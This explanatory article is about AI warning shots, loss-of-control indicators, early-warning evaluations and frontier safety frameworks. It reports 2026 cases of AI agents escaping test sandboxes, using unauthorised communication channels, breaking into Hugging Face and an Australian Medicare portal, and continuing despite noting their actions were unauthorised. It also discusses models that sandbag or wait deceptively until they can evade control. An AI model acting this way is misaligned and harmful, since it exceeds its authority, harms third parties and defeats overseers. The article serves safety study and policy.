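# Warning Shots and the Early Detection of Dangerous AI

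## What an early warning is and when it comes too late

In AI safety, a warning shot is an event that reveals a serious danger from an AI system while people still have time to act. Early-warning detection is the attempt to find such dangers without waiting for such an event. Developers, governments and outside researchers use tests, forecasts and monitoring to look for evidence of danger before the system does harm.

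Warnings are necessary because engineers learn much of what a large AI model can and will do by trying it out after training. They train the model on vast amounts of text and on tasks with rewards, rather than writing out its behaviour line by line. Many of the newest models work as agents, carrying out long tasks on a computer with little supervision and writing and running code as they go. A developer who puts such a system to work, or a government that allows it, needs to know what could show that the system is dangerous while somebody can still stop it.

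Writers on the subject worry most about loss of control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define it as a hypothetical state in which a system has strayed so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the results. They borrow a method from intelligence agencies that distinguishes indicators (behaviours that would in theory point to a coming threat) from indications (documented evidence that the behaviour is occurring). For example, disabling a shutdown script is an indicator, and a record of a real system doing so is an indication. They find indications for all seven of their indicators, including deception and self-preservation, but acknowledge that there was no hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control when the report was published in February 2026.

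### Warning shots, near misses and fire alarms

The term "warning shot" entered the AI safety literature in a 2019 essay by the researcher Paul Christiano, according to AISafety.info's *What is a "warning shot"?*, and people have since used it in two senses. In the narrow sense, a warning shot must be a disaster. The EA Forum's *Warning shot* entry, for instance, requires a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of something even worse by making people more concerned about it. In the broad sense, a warning shot is any AI-caused event that raises concern. If an AI system tried to break out of its containment and its developer caught it before it did any damage, that would be a warning shot only in the broad sense. This difference is easy to overlook in an argument, where someone who expects a warning shot may be predicting mass death or only an alarming entry in a company's logs.

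Past cases suggest that an event can serve as a warning without being a disaster. The research group AI Impacts compiled cases from other technologies in *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), using "warning sign" for any event that raises concern, harmful or not. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did too little harm to measure, but it reinforced a tightening of safety rules that had already begun. For decades afterwards, no company started building a new nuclear plant in the United States. People disagree about whether AI will produce events of this kind and whether governments would respond well to them.

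A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Many near misses are minor, and one becomes a warning shot (in the broad sense) only if somebody notices it and it reveals a serious danger. Other industries deliberately collect data on near misses. International aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame, and the Basel II banking framework treats them as data for managing risk, as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

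Laws also differ on whether developers must report dangerous behavior that has not yet caused harm. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" mainly by harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable models, also covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer who discovers such deception before anyone is hurt may therefore have to report it within 15 days in California but have no serious incident to report in Europe.

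In this literature, a fire alarm is a signal that makes it socially acceptable to act. The usage comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which starts with a 1968 psychology experiment. Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill out a questionnaire in a room that then began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five neither reacted nor reported the smoke, even when it made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who feigned indifference responded only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky thinks people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that an alarm removes this fear by letting everyone know that everyone else has heard it. An alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it works because people have already agreed on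 how to respond.

A fire alarm for AI need not involve any misbehaviour. AISafety.info's *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* gives the example of an AI system winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which would have counted if experts had agreed beforehand that general human-level reasoning would soon follow. Experts never agreed on that or any other sign, and AI systems passed one proposed milestone after another, including chess and Go, without setting off a general alarm.

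### From training to release

A warning can come at any of five stages: while a company trains a model, while it tests the model, while its own staff use it, when the public gets access, and in the months or years afterwards. Companies divide these stages slightly differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) groups training and testing together as "research", followed by internal and then external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

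It may seem natural to treat public release as the moment when danger begins. Events at OpenAI in 2026 show why that is wrong.

In September an OpenAI model still in training exploited a faulty network setting and reached the live internet. The company's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a staff member began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

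In July, some of OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment while the company was measuring how well they could carry out cyberattacks. They broke into a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and held the answers to the test. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* quotes a former OpenAI researcher, Steven Adler, who compares the episode to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through a newer monitoring system, which raised an alert at a point about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. That is encouraging, although OpenAI had built the system after the incident and knew what to look for.

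Use by a company's own staff, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls internal deployment, can last for some time before a model's release. GPT-4 spent roughly six months inside OpenAI before its launch, and Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. They consider this period risky because the models are usually more capable than anything the public has, they often have access to sensitive systems, including the code and machines used to train their successors, and few outsiders can check on them. A safety test just before release comes too late to address these risks. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, by the evaluation group METR, says that such testing does nothing to catch a system that misbehaves during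 training or internal use.

Even so, a developer cannot finish all its testing before it starts using a model, because some faults appear only in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that OpenAI gave to a limited group of staff. The model failed in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI withdrew access, built new tests from the failures and then restored limited access. The trial provided useful warning, but it also meant that an insufficiently tested system was doing real work.

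After release, many more people use the system, including in ways its developer did not foresee, and some warnings come from these users. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of AI cloud services which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. By this stage, the developer may have fewer ways to respond.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people can no longer stop or correct a system. A warning that comes after that moment is useless, even if it is clear.

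The point of no return can pass without a disaster. For example, a model might copy its weights, the numbers that encode everything it has learned, to computers that its developer cannot find. Nobody would have been hurt, and the developer might not have noticed anything, but switching off the original would not switch off the copy. If nobody else could find the copy and shut it down either, the point of no return would already have passed.

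Control can also slip away in small steps. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Tkeshelashvili sketches a model that first withholds information, later misleads people, and finally acts against their intentions, while seeming normal most of the time. To help policymakers decide when to step in, the institute's report sets out a scale of warning levels:

| Level | What people have observed |
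|---|---|
| 0 | No signs of loss of control |
| 1 | Signs in research or controlled tests only |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that agree |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across different real uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls fail and corrective measures do not work |

Verma, another of the report's authors, says the difference between levels 3 and 4 is that people can still reverse the situation at level 3 but may start to lose that ability at level 4. Level 4 is also where measurable harm first appears on the scale. If the scale is roughly right, a government that waits for measurable harm will act just as its options begin to disappear. The scale ranks what people have observed, so a very dangerous system that hid its behaviour well could still sit at level 0 or 1.

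In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found that some existing definitions of loss of control allow for recovery, while others assume there is no clear way back. Their own scheme has a middle category, "bounded" loss of control, for events that do great damage but that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort or expense. A late warning would still be valuable for these events. It would be worthless only in their extreme category, which covers permanent outcomes such as human extinction.

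### Hits, misses and false alarms

A warning system often has to detect misalignment, which is when an AI system pursues something other than what its developers and users intend. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes this from misuse, where a person deliberately does harm with an AI system, and from accidents, where harm follows from a decision whose consequences nobody realised. Misalignment is hard to test for because a misaligned system may behave well during the test. According to Delaney and colleagues, it could deliberately underperform to hide an ability, or behave well under evaluation and pursue other goals afterwards. Stix and colleagues note that even a perfectly aligned system could cause a disaster by malfunctioning, so developers cannot look only for misalignment.

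One possible source of warning is a predictor, a model trained to forecast what will happen, or what sensors will show, if someone takes a given action. An engineer might describe a change to the controls of a chemical plant and ask what the temperature gauges will read an hour later. But the gauges can fail to reflect what happens in the plant, a problem researchers explore with a thought experiment about a diamond in a guarded vault.

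Any source of warning can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A household smoke detector is right when it sounds during a fire (a hit) or stays silent when there is no fire. It is wrong when it stays silent during a fire (a miss) or sounds because of burnt toast (a false alarm).

How much an alarm tells the household depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common fires are among all the evenings in question. Suppose that the detector sounds in 99% of fires and on 1% of evenings without a fire, and that there is a fire on one evening in 10,000. In a million evenings there will be 100 fires, with 99 hits and one miss. There will also be 9,999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred means a fire. If fires broke out on one evening in a hundred, the same detector would produce 9,900 hits and 9,900 false alarms, and half of its alarms would be real. In general, if $b$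 is the base rate, $h$ the share of fires that set off the alarm and $f$ the share of fire-free evenings that do, then

$$P(\text{fire} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{hb}{hb + f(1-b)}.$$

Bad detectors can also look accurate when the event they are meant to detect is rare. If there is a fire on one evening in 10,000, a smoke detector that never sounds because its battery is dead is still right on 99.99% of evenings.

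People tolerate false alarms from smoke detectors because checking the kitchen is easy. Stopping the training of a large AI model is expensive, and repeated false alarms teach people to ignore the next one. OpenAI nonetheless leans towards caution. Under *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), when the company's monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity.

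Nobody knows the base rate of AI catastrophes, because there is no record of past ones to count. A misaligned system, unlike a fire, may also try to avoid detection. Anyone relying on a warning therefore has to ask which signals exist, what each can miss, and how much to trust it.

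## Warning shots: whether they will come and what they change

The simplest signal of danger, and one that nobody has to design, is an AI system doing something alarming and getting caught. People then learn what such systems will do. For years researchers could only argue about whether this would happen before a catastrophe. They got some evidence in 2026, when AI agents built by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems several times.

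### The argument before the incidents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano expects plenty of warning shots. In an online exchange in 2020, he predicted that AI employees would embezzle money, AI assistants would threaten their users and AI soldiers would desert. His prediction assumes that a system can do frightening damage long before it could take over a country, and that AI systems will not all have the same goals, so some will misbehave in ways that have nothing to do with seizing power. It also assumes that people will investigate these failures, because they have to fix them to make AI useful. Christiano gave a 10–20% chance to the alternative, in which every system aims to take over and the only frightening event is a failed attempt.

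Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, held a similar view and estimated probabilities for different kinds of incident. He assumed that AI improves without a sudden jump and that nobody has solved the problem by the time AI systems can do the damage in question. He gave a 95% chance of incidents that do minor damage, 90% for acts comparable to crimes, such as embezzlement, 60% for a disaster that would be huge news, and 20% for an AI system trying and failing to take over the world.

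Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued against Christiano in the 2020 exchange, thought there might be little time for warning shots because he saw only a narrow range of ability between a system too weak to do frightening damage and one too strong to fail if it tried to take over. Christiano asked whether that was true of humans, many of whom could kill people but not conquer a country. The two had been using different standards for warning shots. Kokotajlo counted only events that would change the minds of half of current sceptics, and Christiano pointed out that COVID-19 would probably fail that test as a warning about worse pandemics. Kokotajlo agreed that smaller events could persuade a tenth of sceptics, and that a run of minor incidents might be as persuasive as one big one.

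The argument from patience is harder to answer. A system that wanted control and understood its situation would have reason to behave well until it could win. For this reason, Evan Hubinger, who studies deceptive AI, expected that deception would by default produce no warning shot. Others reply that companies replace their models so often that a system might have to act early or never, and that a system with uneven abilities could overrate its chances. Christiano accepted part of the argument from patience, saying that developers would probably eliminate the clumsy failures one by one until only the patient systems remained. How useful the earlier failures were as a warning would then depend on how far people generalised from them.

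Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt work on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), doubt that people would generalise far enough. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their 2025 book, they argue that there may be warnings but they are unlikely to be clear, since a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet. They also think a superintelligence wouldn't make the kind of clumsy mistake that people survive, so any disaster people live to learn from will come from a much weaker system. Companies could then cite that disaster as a reason to build stronger systems. If a terrorist tricked an AI model into helping with a bioweapon, for example, the developer might reply that a smarter model would have seen through the trick.

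The writer Gwern Branwen objects to the concept of a warning shot. He argues that "warning shot" is a conclusion people reach, not something they observe. Because nothing terrible happened, some people will see a warning shot where others see a minor bug, so somebody who promises to worry "when there is a warning shot" has promised only to worry when something worries them. Fixing the criterion beforehand avoids this circularity. Hubinger's criterion was that a deployed model causes obvious real-world harm because of the problem in question, which even a sceptic could check. This criterion is strict, so deception that a developer finds in the laboratory would not count.

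### What happened in 2026

The incident that drew the most attention came in July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it a "warning shot" for the company and the world. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents discussed tasks with one another through a channel that OpenAI had not given them, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Some agents noted in their written reasoning that their actions were arguably unauthorised, but continued.

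OpenAI had earlier signs of trouble. In late May one of its teams saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July did not know how significant this was. They had the damaged service rebuilt, and the tests resumed. The break-in at Hugging Face followed within days. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it, and an OpenAI security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack two days later.

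The breach in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where nobody read the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived, and the public learned of it on 24 September, 97 days after it happened. OpenAI said it had needed the time between discovery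 and notification to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. The government's own systems had not detected the intrusion either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine that failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

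Anthropic also found its cases by rereading old records. Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three in which Claude models had entered real systems. The models were supposed to attack only simulated targets, but a faulty set-up at an outside testing partner had left them connected to the internet. Two affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which covers four cases, found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment.

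In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar problem. It counted 19 actions by which models tried to compromise real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The researchers traced all 19 to a few connected behaviours, so fewer than 19 separate things went wrong. The institute published the case on 4 August, within about five weeks. The models had internet access and, OpenAI notes, weaker safeguards than the public versions.

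The institute replayed the scenario to test a reassuring explanation, that the models had attacked only because they took everything for an exercise. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate at which it attacked.

These events support Christiano and Shah on one point, since weaker systems did fail first, and often. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* adds 24 cases from public documents, most of them probably from real use, and more than 100 solutions in which a model cheated on a task. Breaking into a government portal is also comparable to a crime, the category to which Shah gave a 90% probability. Kokotajlo's narrow range was wide enough to include at least several months of incidents in which systems could alarm a prime minister but people could still switch them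 off.

The incidents provide almost no evidence about whether AI systems are waiting for a better moment to try to take over. As far as anyone can tell, the agents involved were trying to finish their tasks, not take over anything. A system that was waiting would not have caused an incident, so a record of incidents can't show how many such systems there are. By Hubinger's criterion, there may have been no warning shot in 2026, since the agents in these four cases were being tested and did little obvious harm.

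The incidents also exposed both sides' assumption that people would notice a warning when it came. Most of these warnings sat in company records for weeks. The Australian government could learn nothing from the Medicare breach until September, because only OpenAI had the records, and it waited about four weeks after finding the breach to tell the government.

### What the incidents changed

OpenAI reacted most visibly, with three pauses. Immediately after discovering its role in the Hugging Face attack, it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It restored a more limited way of running code fairly quickly, then examined each kind of work separately, at what it calls great cost and delay to its research. In August it paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two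 weeks. The third pause followed the September escape to the live internet.

The incidents explain only part of this. OpenAI attributes the August pause to both the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. OpenAI's own rules would have required stronger safeguards for Astra even without the incident. The company had also withdrawn a long-running model from its staff over unexpected failures, a decision it described on 20 July, the day before it disclosed its part in the attack. It was therefore already willing to interrupt its work when a model misbehaved. The September pause has a clearer cause. OpenAI had relied on the assumption that the model could not reach the internet, and paused when the model did.

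The changes to containment are also easier to trace to the incidents. After July, OpenAI restricted internet access, put more computing power into monitoring its models' written reasoning, and began building more isolated test environments. After September, it added two independent barriers, either of which would have blocked that month's escape. Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training.

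Australia offers the best evidence that an incident can change a government's mind. In December 2025 the government abandoned its plan for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI in favour of relying on existing law, as Mondaq's *Australia Now Has A National AI Plan. Now What?* explains. After the Medicare breach it ordered a rapid review, and in November 2026 it accepted all 18 recommendations. It now plans a safety regulator that can impose large penalties, and it is considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Companies would also have to report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents.

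Even here the breach was only one cause, since the government was already working on national AI standards. Information Age describes the incident as giving the government "more fuel" for legislation. The bill is not due in parliament until 2027. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported that OpenAI will probably face no penalty because the breach broke no current law.

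The main reporting rules elsewhere, California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act, were in force before the incidents. The AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents within 15 days and the most serious within two. In September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report about another case, in which its agents had taken over a German wiki, but would not say when it received the report. According to Fortune (2026), no US legislation required OpenAI to disclose the case. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and the company had refused to answer.

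The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The agreement came two months after the Hugging Face attack and would be useful if a worse attack crossed a border. But the two governments had other reasons to talk about AI, so the timing alone doesn't show that the incidents led to the agreement.

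In response to the incidents, the companies responsible quickly made expensive changes, and the one country whose government had been a victim changed direction. As far as the public record shows, no government stopped the development of more capable models because of the incidents.

### Why people discount warnings

Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument offers one explanation. In the smoke-filled-room experiment, 75% of students who sat alone reported the smoke. If students in groups of three had decided independently at that rate, about 98% of groups would have produced at least one report, since $1 - 0.25^3 \approx 0.98$. Only 38% did. The students were all watching each other for a reaction, and because everyone looked calm, they concluded that there was probably no emergency. Yudkowsky thinks AI researchers are in a similar position, and that no event will make it clear to all of them at once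 that it is now acceptable to worry.

The parallel is limited because the students had a few minutes, an ambiguous sign and no way to discuss it without embarrassment, whereas companies and governments have months and can consult each other openly. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. A company that hesitates to raise an alarm alone has good reason to want a rule that requires every company to do so.

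Another explanation is that people often see a near miss as a success. Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested this in experiments published in 2008. Participants, who included NASA staff, read about a spacecraft project whose manager had skipped safety checks under time pressure. The researchers varied only the outcome. In one version the mission went well. In another a design flaw caused a fault, and the craft survived only because the sun happened to be in a convenient position. In the third the same fault destroyed the mission. Participants judged the manager about as favourably after the near miss as after the trouble-free mission, and less favourably after the failure.

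If people judge AI developers the same way, each incident that injures no one could make the next risk look smaller. Branwen predicts this and compares it to the run-up to industrial accidents, when staff get used to faults that have not yet hurt anybody. Albanese was more careful in responding to the Medicare breach. He called its direct effects minor but added that a similar event elsewhere might be more serious.

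A warning can also have less effect when people are confused about what caused the harm. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, imagines an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment and kills several thousand patients. The first reports come from one hospital at a time and attribute the deaths to a power cut or a faulty software update. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on, and those who still care disagree about what it means. The 2026 incidents were easier to explain because the companies had records of what their agents did and, in some cases, of their written reasoning. But the public learned of this only because the companies chose to investigate and publish what they found. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that there is still no clear standard for reporting this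 kind of misalignment.

Even when everyone understands a warning, competition may stop them from acting on it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy an AI system that could do all human mental work. Let $V$ be the value of winning, $I$ the cost of deploying, $S$ the share of the prize that goes to the loser, $\pi$ the probability that the system is safe, and $D$ the damage that each side suffers if it isn't. The side that deploys first (the leader) and the side that doesn't (the follower) can then expect

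$$L = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I, \qquad F = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D.$$

The expected damage, $(1-\pi)D$, is the same in both expressions, because a catastrophe would hit both sides. It therefore cancels when a competitor compares leading with following, and leading becomes the better choice once the prize exceeds

$$V_P = \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi}.$$

Deploying is worthwhile in itself, however, only if $L$ is above zero, which requires a prize larger than

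$$V_S = \frac{I + (1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi}.$$

Suppose the winner takes everything ($S=0$), the chance of safety is one half, deploying costs 1 and a catastrophe costs each side 10. Then $V_P$ is 2 and $V_S$ is 12. With a prize of 6, the leader expects to lose 3 and the follower 5, so each side rushes to deploy even though both expect a loss. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". Now suppose a warning shot convinces both sides that a catastrophe would cost 20. $V_P$ stays at 2 while $V_S$ rises to 22, so the region grows and the race continues.

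A warning can even speed up the race if each side thinks itself the more careful one, because the more each fears a catastrophe, the more urgently it wants to deploy before its rival. For example, if a competitor puts its own chance of safety at 50% and its rival's at 45%, its threshold for deploying first falls from 1 to zero when the loss from a catastrophe rises from 10 to 20.

The model's weak point is its assumption about the rival. The damage cancels only because a competitor that holds back expects the other side to deploy anyway, with the same risk. If it were confident that the other side would wait, it would lose nothing by holding back, while deploying would bring an expected loss of 3. A warning that doubled the expected damage would then strengthen the case for restraint. Tan accepts that reliable monitoring could produce such a truce while neither side is close to deployment,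 but expects both sides to race to deploy near the end. A warning shot might lower people's estimate of $\pi$ instead of raising $D$. If the estimate fell from one half to one quarter, $V_P$ would double to 4, which would slow the race a little.

OpenAI's pauses don't refute the model, because they only interrupted training for days or weeks, while the model deals with a final, winner-takes-all deployment. Tan concludes that a warning shot would help only if it led governments to change the pay-offs, by making the winner share the prize or imposing a large penalty for unsafe deployment. In the example above, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 45%, or the leader would have to risk a penalty of 20, twice the damage to one side. Australia's planned penalties would be a small step in that direction.

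All these explanations concern how people respond after an event. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute instead asked people how much future events would change their views. It brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them forecasters with strong records, and had them work through each other's arguments for eight weeks. At the start, the median worried participant put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 25%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%. By the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%.

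The participants then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether a leading evaluation group would judge that an AI system could survive on its own outside a controlled environment, including by resisting attempts to switch it off. The institute calculated that learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

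That figure is an average over both possible answers, so a surprising event could move people further. The institute illustrates an informative question with a sceptic who starts at 1% and sees a one-in-five chance of some telling event. If the event happened, the sceptic's estimate would rise to about 3.4%, still far below the worried group's. Both groups thought a change of mind among their own peers would be highly informative, which suggests people wait for others to react in this debate too.

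### Agreeing on a response in advance

If people are bad at interpreting a warning when it comes, they could decide beforehand what would count as one and how they would respond. The Institute for Security and Technology has attempted this with a five-level warning scale, which runs from signs seen only in research to a failure of all controls. The scale is meant to show policymakers when to pause, take stock and intervene, without requiring them to understand the technical details.

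The scale was published in February 2026, and the incidents later that year show how hard it is to apply. The Medicare breach began in an internal test, which suggests level 1, but ended in a real government system, which suggests level 2. Someone who counts all the year's break-ins together could argue for level 3, a consistent pattern across different real uses. If a government has promised to intervene at level 3, a developer would have a strong incentive to argue for level 1, which is one reason to have outsiders review developers' claims about risk.

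Vague commitments are easier to make than specific ones, but they are harder to enforce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that stronger evidence of "imminent, concrete danger" may eventually justify much more significant action. He said this before the 2026 incidents and did not specify how strong the evidence would have to be, so nobody can say whether those incidents were enough.

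A precise commitment can also fail in practice. In September OpenAI expected the training run that had reached the internet to stop automatically. It didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reported that they stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. Without practice, several governments sharing a rule would probably do worse than a single company did with its own.

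Elmore warns against tying plans too closely to particular scenarios. AI can go wrong in too many ways to list, and people who have learned to expect one sequence of events may not recognise another. She would rather teach the public the general rule of pausing whatever looks dangerous while somebody investigates. Yudkowsky and Soares also put preparation first. They point out that the September 11 attacks led to the overthrow of Iraq's government, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, because some US officials already wanted to overthrow it and were ready to use the opportunity. The example shows that prepared people can turn a shock into policy, even if the policy has little to do with the shock.

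When plans depend on warning shots, researchers who believe that the danger is great and that only an incident will persuade anyone have a motive to present weak evidence as strong, or even to provoke an incident. A trigger for action that depends on publicly checkable facts, such as whether an agent entered a system without permission, leaves less room for exaggeration than one that depends on how alarmed experts are. But it will still miss any system that shows no sign of danger until it is ready to act.

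## Tests and forecasts made before a system is released

Developers can look for dangerous abilities before a model misbehaves by giving it a dangerous task in a controlled setting, such as breaking into a dummy computer network, and seeing how far it gets. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, proposed using such tests as early warnings. Developers would test whether a model has abilities that could do extreme harm and whether it is inclined to use them, then use the results to decide whether to go ahead with training or release. Anthropic published the first company framework of this kind later that year, and 11 other companies have followed, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

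### How far below the danger to set the alarm

Google DeepMind (2024) said that it works out how a model could cause severe harm and finds the lowest level of ability at which the model could play a part. It calls this a Critical Capability Level. It then builds "early warning evaluations" to show when a model is getting close to that level, and runs them often enough to have notice before the model reaches it.

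The alarm therefore has to go off some way below the critical level. Suppose the danger begins when a model can carry out a cyberattack that would take a skilled person 40 hours. The length of attack that models can manage doubles every three months, the developer tests every three months, and building safeguards takes another three months. An alert level of 20 hours would be too high, because a model that manages 19 hours in January would not set off the alarm. By the April test it would manage 38 hours, and it would cross the critical level within days, almost three months before the safeguards were ready. With an alert level of 10 hours, a model just under that level in January would set off the alarm in April at about 20 hours. It would reach 40 hours in July, as the developer finished its safeguards.

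In general, if $D$ is the critical level, $d$ the doubling time, $T$ the time between tests and $L$ the time needed to prepare, the alert level $A$ must satisfy

$$A \le \frac{D}{2^{(T+L)/d}}.$$

The margin is the ratio $D/A$. If safeguards take three months to build, the smallest safe margins are:

| Ability doubles every | Margin if tests are 3 months apart | Margin if tests are 6 months apart |
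|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| 3 months | 4 | 8 |
| 2 months | 8 | 23 |

The doubling time is in the exponent, so an error in it can change the alert level a great deal. A developer that assumes seven months when the true figure is two will set the level far too high. The developer also has to allow for tests that understate what a model can do. If better prompting could double the score, the alert level has to be halved again, from 10 hours to 5 in the example.

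A wide margin can set off the alarm too early. If a developer chose a margin of 8 and the ability then doubled only every seven months, the alarm would go off up to 21 months before the danger arrived. The developer would have to maintain precautions all that time or explain why it was not acting on the alarm.

Anthropic tried to set a margin for its tests in the first version of its policy but could not do so reliably. In one area of risk, the tests were supposed to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that its techniques could not give confident predictions of this kind and that it had relied on rough ones. It had also finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. The longer interval may have produced better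 tests, but it also required a wider margin. If an ability doubles every four months, adding three months between tests requires a margin about 1.7 times as wide.

### What the frameworks require and what has set them off

Google DeepMind's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro describes an early warning that worked as intended. The model had passed the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but had not reached the critical level above it. The company thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

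Since April 2026, Google DeepMind has also used Tracked Capability Levels in some areas, as described in an update to an older post (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* includes one for stealth and situational awareness (a model's understanding of its own circumstances). Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels but objects that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

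OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, and the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second framework to meet new laws, but it still calls the older one the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

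OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is at the Critical level for cyberattacks and the High level for biological and chemical weapons. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that is High for AI self-improvement, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post in the newsletter thezvi that quotes the company's safety documentation at length. The self-improvement tests resemble the work of an AI researcher. In one, the model has to work out why an experiment failed by reading its code and logs. In another, it tries to cut the time needed to train a small language model.

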